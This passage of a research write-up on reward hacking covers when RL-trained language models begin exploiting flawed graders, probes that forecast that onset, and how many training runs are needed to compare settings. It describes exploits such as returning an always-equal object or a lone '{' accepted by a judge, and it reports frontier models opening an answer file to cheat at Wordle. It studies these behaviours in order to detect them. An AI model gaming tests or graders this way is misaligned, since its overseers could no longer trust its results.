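Even an exact starting rate would not be enough to predict when the exploit will take hold, because Deng and colleagues argue that the timing depends on the whole training recipe. A developer can also look for signs of trouble during the run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. One flaw let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected output.

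At each checkpoint, the model was given the same set of cheating solutions and answered three questions about each: whether it does the task, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and, if it could pass without doing the task, how. Two other models graded each reply from 0 to 5. The overall score is the share of cheating solutions for which all three replies earned at least 4. The score measures how well the model can explain a known exploit, not how often it uses one.

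The score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25% of responses near step 164. This lead depends on both thresholds, and it would be shorter if hacking were detected at 5% of responses. Beigi, Jin and Huang call their 35% threshold descriptive.

The signal also came after the model had first found an exploit. In one example from training, the model was already returning the always-equal object at step 40, as a mistaken attempt to solve the problem. By step 140, its reasoning described the answer as wrong but good enough to pass. This fits EleutherAI's observation that early exploits look accidental and later ones deliberate. The probes may therefore help predict when cheating will become common, but not when the model will first discover how to cheat.

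These scores seem to add something to a direct count. Among checkpoints with hacking rates below 5%, those with a low score averaged 5% twenty steps later, and those with a high score averaged 37%. Beigi and colleagues base this on 200 checkpoints from before onset, but don't say how many runs the checkpoints came from. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

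The group also looked for the same three abilities in the model's internal activations, and found them a few steps earlier than in its replies. But they derived the activation patterns from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already established. A developer could therefore use this method only after seeing hacking in an earlier run, and the patterns from that run might not apply to the next one.

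A model can score well without cheating. When the researchers switched to a secure grader, hacking fell from 40% to 3% while the score stayed at about 73%. After they restored the flawed grader, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They see this faster return as a sign that the model had kept its ability to hack. The remaining 3% hacking rate offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the speed, since the second period of training began with a much higher rate of exploits to reinforce than the first.

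### Exploits nobody has listed

All these methods require someone to describe the exploit in advance. Counting needs a detector, EleutherAI's donor needed examples of the exploits it was supposed to reveal, and Beigi and colleagues' probes need a set of cheating solutions. EleutherAI points out that even a precise estimate for one class of exploit could miss another class with a higher probability.

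A gold check comes closest to covering the rest. A developer can count every response that passes the grader but fails the gold check, whatever trick it uses. If 4,000 responses contained none, the bound of 0.075% would apply to the combined rate of all exploits the gold check can catch. But graders also accept honest mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of responses, the sample contains about 200 wrongly accepted responses, and an unknown exploit with a starting rate of 0.05% would account for about two of them. Someone would have to read all 200 and recognise that those two weren't honest mistakes.

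## How many training runs a comparison needs

Two runs with the same policy, grader and settings can start exploiting the grader many steps apart, because each run samples different rollouts and learns from them. If a developer lowers the learning rate and exploitation begins 40 steps later, the change may have caused the delay, or another run at the old learning rate might have started just as late. The developer can only find out by repeating the runs. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the delay and on how much the starting step varies between repeats.

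### One run gives one onset

A 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues contains 76,800 rollouts, but it provides only one onset for any given exploit. The rollouts aren't independent evidence, because they all come from one changing policy. If an exploit happens to earn a few extra rewards early on, it becomes more common in every later step.

Suppose a developer trains one policy at each of two learning rates and samples 200 outputs from each policy at step 100. One policy produces 40 exploits and the other 10. If the two policies cheated equally often, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be below 0.0001 by a standard test, so the policies almost certainly differ. But two policies trained at the same learning rate could also differ this much, and sampling 20,000 outputs from each wouldn't rule that out.

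Experiments with simulated robots show that a handful of runs can suggest a difference between two algorithms when they are actually the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups had clearly different average learning curves, and a t-test, which compares two averages, gave p = 0.0016. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got p = 0.031.

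Language models can vary just as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds of one fine-tuning recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or recipe produced. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek every time, and at nearly the same length. The spread of one measurement is therefore a poor guide to the spread of another, and onsets may vary widely even when a recipe's accuracy is stable.

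### When runs share a starting checkpoint

A random seed controls only some of the randomness in an experiment. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three GRPO runs that trained small models to find items on a computer screen. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run drew, their order and the sampling of rollouts. The runs' accuracies differed by at most 0.9 points, but all three started from identical weights, so this spread excludes any variation that repeating the fine-tuning would have caused. Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee an identical repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that calculations on graphics processors can vary from one execution to the next.

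Runs from one checkpoint share its quirks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of runs from separate checkpoints. If k checkpoints each start m runs, the variance of the average log onset is

(variance between checkpoints ÷ k) + (variance between runs from one checkpoint ÷ km)

When the two variances are equal, twelve runs from three checkpoints give only about as much precision as five runs from separate checkpoints. Adding more runs from the same three checkpoints reduces only the second term.

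Lyu and colleagues checked how much this matters for their own results. They pooled the 12 main runs that had an onset and the six two-exploit runs, then counted the cases in which exposure correctly identified the first exploit and a simpler score did not. They repeated the count by checkpoint, treating a score as correct for a checkpoint only if it was correct in every run that started there and had an onset.

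| Unit of evidence | Exposure right, acceptance rate wrong | p-value | Exposure right, starting rate wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 runs | 10 | 0.002 | 12 | 0.0005 |
| 9 checkpoints | 7 | 0.016 | 5 | 0.063 |

The reverse never happened in either count. Exposure's advantage over acceptance rate is still statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but its advantage over the starting rate no longer is.

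The right unit of replication depends on the claim. A starting rate is a property of a checkpoint, so an experiment on starting rates needs many checkpoints. An experiment on how quickly models learn can start both settings from the same checkpoint, which removes one source of noise, but it still needs several checkpoints to show that the result isn't specific to one.

### How widely onsets vary

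The spread of onsets grows in proportion to their size, so it makes sense to measure it on a logarithmic scale. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the natural logs of the onsets had a standard deviation of 0.38 around the fitted exposure formula. If repeats of one setting varied this much around a typical onset of step 100, about two thirds of their onsets would fall between steps 68 and 146. The onsets of two runs with identical settings would then differ by at least a factor of two about one time in five.

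That figure comes from 12 runs with different judges and exposures, not from repeats of one setting. Errors in the formula inflate it, and it may miss some variation because the runs share starting policies. Even if the formula is exactly right, the 95% interval from 12 points is about 0.27 to 0.67.

In a test by Deng and colleagues, the median onset of five real runs differed from that of five repeat runs by 23.5% on average. If log onsets are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the difference between two medians of five has a standard deviation of about 0.76σ, so an average difference of 23.5% implies a σ of about 0.38. Excluding the recipe with a difference of exactly zero, which probably had no onsets, raises the estimate to about 0.43.

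The close agreement is partly luck, because the two figures measure different things. Deng and colleagues' repeats also kept the same prompt order, so their spread doesn't include the effect of a new order. The spread also seems to differ between recipes. The same calculation gives about 0.15 when training starts with easy prompts and 0.67 when the most-hacked prompts come last, although ten runs are too few to measure either value well.

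Onsets may vary much less in some settings. Lyu and colleagues did two-exploit runs in three settings, twice each, and the two onsets for a setting differed by at most 10 steps. These pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.39, and evaluating every 10 steps could have hidden small differences. A value near 0.4 is a reasonable starting point for planning, and developers can revise it after measuring the spread in their own set-up.

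This much variation can change the order of a ranking. Deng and colleagues ranked the eight recipes by onset separately in each group of five runs, and the rank correlation between the two groups was only 0.67.

### From the spread to the number of runs

Suppose a developer trains n runs under each of two settings, and one setting multiplies the typical onset by r. The expected log onsets then differ by ln r. The average of n log onsets has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √n, so the difference between the two settings' averages has a standard deviation of σ × √(2 ÷ n).

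For a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. An 80% chance of success, the usual target for statistical power, requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. Solving for n gives

runs per setting = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ (ln r)²

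With σ = 0.38 and r = 2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.144 ÷ 0.480, or about 4.7, which rounds up to five runs per setting. But the formula assumes σ is known, while a t-test has to estimate it from the same few runs, so its power with five runs per setting is only about 70%. Six runs per setting raise it to about 80%.

The table also gives the computing time for both settings. Lyu and colleagues' judge runs averaged 4.8 hours on one GPU, while Deng and colleagues' coding runs used about 13 GPU-hours with the smaller model and 49 with the larger one.

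| Ratio of onsets | Runs per setting by the formula | Runs per setting for a t-test | GPU-hours, judge runs | GPU-hours, coding (0.6B) | GPU-hours, coding (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 58 | 160 | 590 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 15 | 144 | 400 | 1,470 |
| 1.25 | 46 | 47 | 451 | 1,250 | 4,600 |

Detecting a 25% delay in onset with the larger coding model would take about half as much computing as all 325 of Deng and colleagues' runs. A developer can reduce this somewhat by stopping each run soon after onset occurs.

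Small experiments can detect only large effects. With three runs per setting, the ratio has to be about 3.2 for an 80% chance of detection. It has to be about 1.65 with ten runs, the number Deng and colleagues used for each recipe in their main test.

The required number of runs grows with the square of σ, so a poor estimate of the spread can make the planned number much too low or too high. For a twofold difference, the formula gives 3 runs per setting at the low end of the interval for Lyu and colleagues' figure and 15 at the high end. Colas and colleagues warn that small pilot experiments tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, a five-run pilot happens to give a low estimate, and the researcher plans 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final sample larger than the formula suggests.

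For most timing experiments, 20 pilot runs would use more compute than the experiment itself. The developer can instead begin with one setting, estimate σ from its first ten runs and then fix the final number of runs. Those ten runs count towards the result, and the developer fixes the number before seeing any difference between the settings.

Colas and colleagues also recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two settings to have different spreads. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report the size of the effect with an interval instead of a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games and found that median scores needed 50 to 100 runs to stabilize. Published comparisons on these games usually had three to five runs.

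An interval is especially useful for onsets because a delay is easier to detect than to measure. If six runs per setting show a twofold delay and σ is 0.38, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. That is good evidence of a delay, but a developer still can't tell whether it adds 20% or 230% to the training time before onset.

Comparing many settings requires even more runs. Eight recipes make 28 pairs. With a false-positive limit of 0.05 per pair, one or two pairs would look different by chance even if all eight recipes were the same. Colas and colleagues suggest dividing the limit by the number of comparisons, which here doubles the number of runs needed per recipe.

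### Runs that never reach onset

These calculations assume that every run reaches onset. Suppose the typical onset is step 200 under one setting and step 400 under another, σ is 0.38, and every run ends at step 300. About 14% of runs under the first setting and 78% under the second would then be censored. The way a researcher handles them changes the result:

- Dropping the censored runs leaves average onsets of about 181 and 241, a ratio of 1.3.
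- Recording them as onsets at step 300 gives about 195 and 286, a ratio of 1.5.
- The true ratio is 2.

Both shortcuts make the delay look smaller because they affect the slower setting more. Deng and colleagues use the last step, but this causes less error because they compare medians, which stay correct as long as more than half of the runs reach onset. If most runs under both settings are censored, both medians equal the last step, and the comparison shows no difference even if the true difference is large.

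For a developer who wants to stop before exploitation is likely, an early point in the distribution is safer and more useful than the median. Deng and colleagues also forecast the step by which 20% of runs have reached onset, and penalize a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. On this measure, their simulator was hardly better than five real runs, with an average loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083.

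### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed. They usually use a survival curve, which here shows the share of runs that have not yet reached onset. Whenever runs reach onset, the curve falls by the proportion of the remaining runs that did so at that step.

For example, in a set of six runs, three have onsets at steps 60, 90 and 140, a hardware fault ends one at step 100, and two finish at step 300 without an onset. The curve falls to 5/6 at step 60 and to 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3 at step 90. The interrupted run then drops out, leaving three runs without an onset, so the curve falls to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 at step 140. The median onset is step 140, the first step at which the curve is below one half. The interrupted run still counts in the calculations at steps 60 and 90 because it had no onset by step 100.

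This works only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to when onset would have occurred. If a developer stops a run because its reward is rising suspiciously fast, the run was probably close to onset, and treating it as an ordinary censored run makes the setting look safer than it is.

The log-rank test compares two survival curves. Suppose a run reaches onset at step 90, when eight runs remain under setting A and four under setting B. If the setting made no difference, the chance that this run belonged to A would be 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. The test adds up these chances over all onsets to get A's expected number of onsets, then compares that with the actual number. Runs that end before onset are counted among the remaining runs until they end.

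The hazard is the chance that a run without an onset so far will reach it at the next step. The Cox model, a regression method for survival data, assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout:

hazard at step t = baseline hazard at step t × exp(b × factor)

Lyu and colleagues fitted such a model to the 33 seeded main runs. Each one-unit increase in log exposure multiplied the hazard by 10.5, so doubling the exposure multiplied it by about 5. The 95% interval for the 10.5 is wide, from 5.1 to 58.8, because the fit included only 12 first onsets.

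In survival analysis, power depends on the number of onsets, not the number of runs. Schoenfeld's formula, a standard result for the log-rank test, gives the total for two groups of equal size:

onsets needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

For a hazard ratio of 2, this is about 66. If only half of the runs reach onset, the experiment needs about 132 runs.

Detecting a doubled hazard takes far more runs than the 12 in the table for a twofold delay, because doubling the hazard is equivalent to halving the onset time only when the hazard is constant. The hazard is constant while a policy waits for its first reward from a very rare exploit, and such waits have a standard deviation of about 1.28 on the log scale. Onsets with a spread of only 0.38 are more tightly clustered, so their hazard starts low and then climbs steeply. Under the Weibull distribution, a common model of failure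 times, halving these onsets multiplies the hazard by about 10. A timing comparison therefore needs many more runs when most of the delay comes from finding the exploit than when most of it comes from the exploit's growth afterward.

A single hazard ratio can be the wrong summary when some runs never collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe ten repeated runs, of which five never collapsed. For a recipe like that, the share of runs that collapse matters more than when they collapse. Showing that a change lowers this share from 50% to 25% would take about 55 runs per setting.

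### First cheats in ten games of Wordle

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) recorded data of this kind without training any models. They gave language models text-based games and a set of mock files, some of which offered a way to cheat. In Wordle, where a player guesses a five-letter word, one file contained the answer, and a program flagged every model that opened it.

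The group tested how long models take to start cheating. Each model played 20 sequences of ten games in a row, with memory of the earlier games in the sequence. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first cheating. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this test.

For each game, Roth and colleagues plot the share of sequences in which the model had cheated by then, which is one minus the survival curve. Sequences without a cheat are censored at game ten, and the curve has to include them. If a model cheated in game two of 5 sequences and never in the other 15, a curve based on only the 5 would reach 100% at game two instead of 25%.

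The models' weights never changed, so one sequence couldn't influence another. Each sequence therefore counts as a separate piece of evidence, but the ten games within it don't. Roth and colleagues found that a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, and they call hacking "addictive". Part of this pattern could arise even if the first cheat had no effect on later games. For example, if a model cheated in every game of half its sequences and in no game of the others, it would cheat in 50% of games overall but in 100% of games after a first cheat.

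Twenty sequences per model are enough to detect only large differences. Even if two models cheated in every sequence, the 40 first cheats would give an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of about 2.4. Zero cheats in 20 sequences is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% per sequence, so the two models that never cheated may still be capable of it.

The data also can't replace training runs. A model that cheats in game five does so because of what it saw in games one to four, and none of that carries over to the next sequence, whereas training permanently changes the model's weights.

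### The smallest possible p-value

Some experiments have too few runs to produce a p-value below 0.05, whatever their results. Suppose the two runs in each pair differ only in whether the problems are hard or easy, and in every pair only the run with hard problems begins exploiting the grader. If difficulty had no effect, either run would be equally likely to be the one that did. Five identical results would have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, and six would have 0.031. A paired experiment therefore needs at least six informative pairs to get below 0.05, even if all of them have the same result.

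A pair of runs is informative only if exactly one of them has an onset. Lyu and colleagues trained 12 pairs, of which seven were informative, and all seven differed in the same direction, for a p-value of 0.016. But if each pair has a 7 in 12 chance of being informative, a repeat with 12 new pairs would have fewer than six informative ones about 19% of the time. The p-value would then be above 0.05 even if every informative pair agreed.

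Unpaired runs have similar limits. With three runs per setting, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups, and only one puts the three latest runs in a given group. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. It falls to 0.029 with four runs per setting and 0.008 with five. A t-test can give lower p-values, as it did with the ten identical robot runs, but only by assuming a distribution shape that is impossible to confirm with so few runs.

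More runs don't always lower the smallest p-value a comparison can reach. To test the effect of the seeding dose, Lyu and colleagues compared their random division of the exploits into dose groups with all 252,252 possible divisions. Only four exploits reached onset in the core runs, so the two-sided p-value could not have been below 0.017, even if the highest doses had accounted for as many of the onsets as the design allowed. The actual value, 0.056, was not far above that minimum. More runs with the same four exploits would not lower the minimum much, so the experiment needed onsets from more kinds of exploit.

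The same reasoning applies to Deng and colleagues' search for prompt orders that delay hacking. The claim that designed orders delay it rests on a comparison of four designed orders with four ordinary ones, however many times each was repeated. If all four designed orders had later onsets than all four ordinary ones, the two-sided p-value would again be 0.029, the smallest possible.

### How the measurement changes the date

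The evaluation schedule limits how precisely an onset can be measured. If evaluations run every 10 steps, an onset recorded at step 50 may have occurred at any step from 41 to 50. This adds an error of about 3 steps, which hardly matters when onsets vary by 40% between repeated runs. With evaluations every 50 steps and a typical onset at step 100, the error is about 14 steps, and a comparison needs about 14% more runs.

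The size of each test matters too. If an exploit never appeared at step 0 and now appears in 3% of outputs, a test of 200 outputs has about an 8% chance of showing the 5-point rise that Lyu and colleagues require. Two separate tests in a row would both show it less than 1% of the time, which is why they require two consecutive evaluations. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about failed training runs, Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

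Researchers can also fool themselves by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Testing 12 unrelated definitions of onset would give at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 46% of the time. Real definitions overlap, so the true risk is lower, but it is still above 5%. For their study of planted judge biases, Wang and colleagues fixed 12 threshold pairs in advance. Five authors then checked whether the shortcut was visible around the dates those thresholds gave, without knowing which dates they were. Lyu and colleagues instead repeated their main test with other thresholds, and exposure's AUROC stayed 0.037 to 0.041 above that of acceptance rate.

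Agarwal and colleagues found a case in which differing definitions of the score reversed a result. Some papers on Atari games reported the best score during training, and others reported the score at the end. This made an algorithm called CURL look better than one called DER, although DER was better when both were measured the same way.

Recording a prediction before training removes this freedom. If the prediction specifies a direction, a one-sided test is fair, and it needs about 21% fewer runs than a two-sided test for the same power. It can reach p = 0.031 with five informative pairs instead of six.

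Forecasts of the onset step also need repeated tests. Lyu and colleagues' 90% windows contained the onset in all nine tests. That result would not be surprising even if the windows caught only 80% of onsets, and it doesn't rule out a true rate as low as 72%.

### A design for testing the starting rate

No published experiment has changed only the starting rate and repeated each setting often enough to measure the delay. The set-up of Lyu and colleagues would suit such a test. A researcher could seed a single exploit, the lone "{", and train against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepts it 69% of the time. The test would compare the onset at starting rates of 2% and 1%.

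The earlier arithmetic gives three predictions for a rise of 5 percentage points:

| If the exploit | Onset at 1% compared with 2% |
|---|---|
| grows steadily in log-odds | 1.4 times as late |
| needs a fixed number of rewards at its initial rate | 2 times as late |
| grows in proportion to its current share | 2.3 times as late |

Detecting the smallest of these delays with σ = 0.38 takes 19 runs per setting by the formula, or 21 after the correction for a t-test. Since 1.4 and 2 also differ by a factor of about 1.4, the same 42 runs (21 per setting) could distinguish steady growth from a fixed number of rewards. Separating 2 from 2.3 would take roughly 100 runs per setting.

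Since the starting rate depends on the checkpoint, each of the 42 runs needs its own checkpoint. The researcher would make these in 21 pairs, using the same honest fine-tuning examples and later the same prompt order for both checkpoints in a pair, and different ones for other pairs. If onsets within a pair tend to be early or late together, the comparison becomes more precise without more runs.

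The measured starting rates matter more than the share of seeded examples. In the two-exploit runs, replacing 2% of the examples with "{" led to a starting rate of about 2.5%. At a starting rate of 1%, a sample of 4,000 responses would contain about 40 exploits, which is enough to spot a badly mismatched pair and rebuild it before training. Researchers have to set the rule for rebuilding in advance, or they might keep only convenient pairs.

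At a 2% starting rate, the exposure would be about 3.5 rewarded exploits per step, and the earlier runs suggest an onset between about steps 50 and 80. At 1%, the exposure would be about 1.8, just below the lowest value that led to an onset in the main runs. It would therefore be sensible to raise the limit from 300 steps to 600, test every 5 steps, and stop a run once two tests in a row confirm the onset. If each run took 2 to 4.8 hours, as 300-step runs did in the earlier experiments, the total would be about 84 to 202 GPU-hours, compared with 242 for Lyu and colleagues' whole study.

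Before the first run, the researcher would record the threshold, the test schedule, the step limit and the three predicted ratios. After the runs, the researcher would average the log ratio of the two onsets across pairs, convert the average back to a ratio, and report it with a 95% interval. If the estimated ratio were 2, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.6, which excludes steady growth. If it were 1.4, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.8, which excludes both no delay and a doubling. If several runs reached step 600 without an onset, the researcher would replace the average with a Cox model that compares the runs within each pair.

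A researcher who only wants to know which law holds could compare 1% with 0.1% instead. The predicted onset is about 2.2 times as late under steady growth and 10 times as late under a fixed number of rewards. Four runs per setting would be enough to tell these apart, but the rarer exploit might need more than 1,000 steps, so the experiment might not use less compute. The rarer setting would also be hard to prepare, because 0.1% of 2,000 fine-tuning examples is only two. Measuring the resulting rate as precisely as before would take about 40,000 responses per checkpoint.
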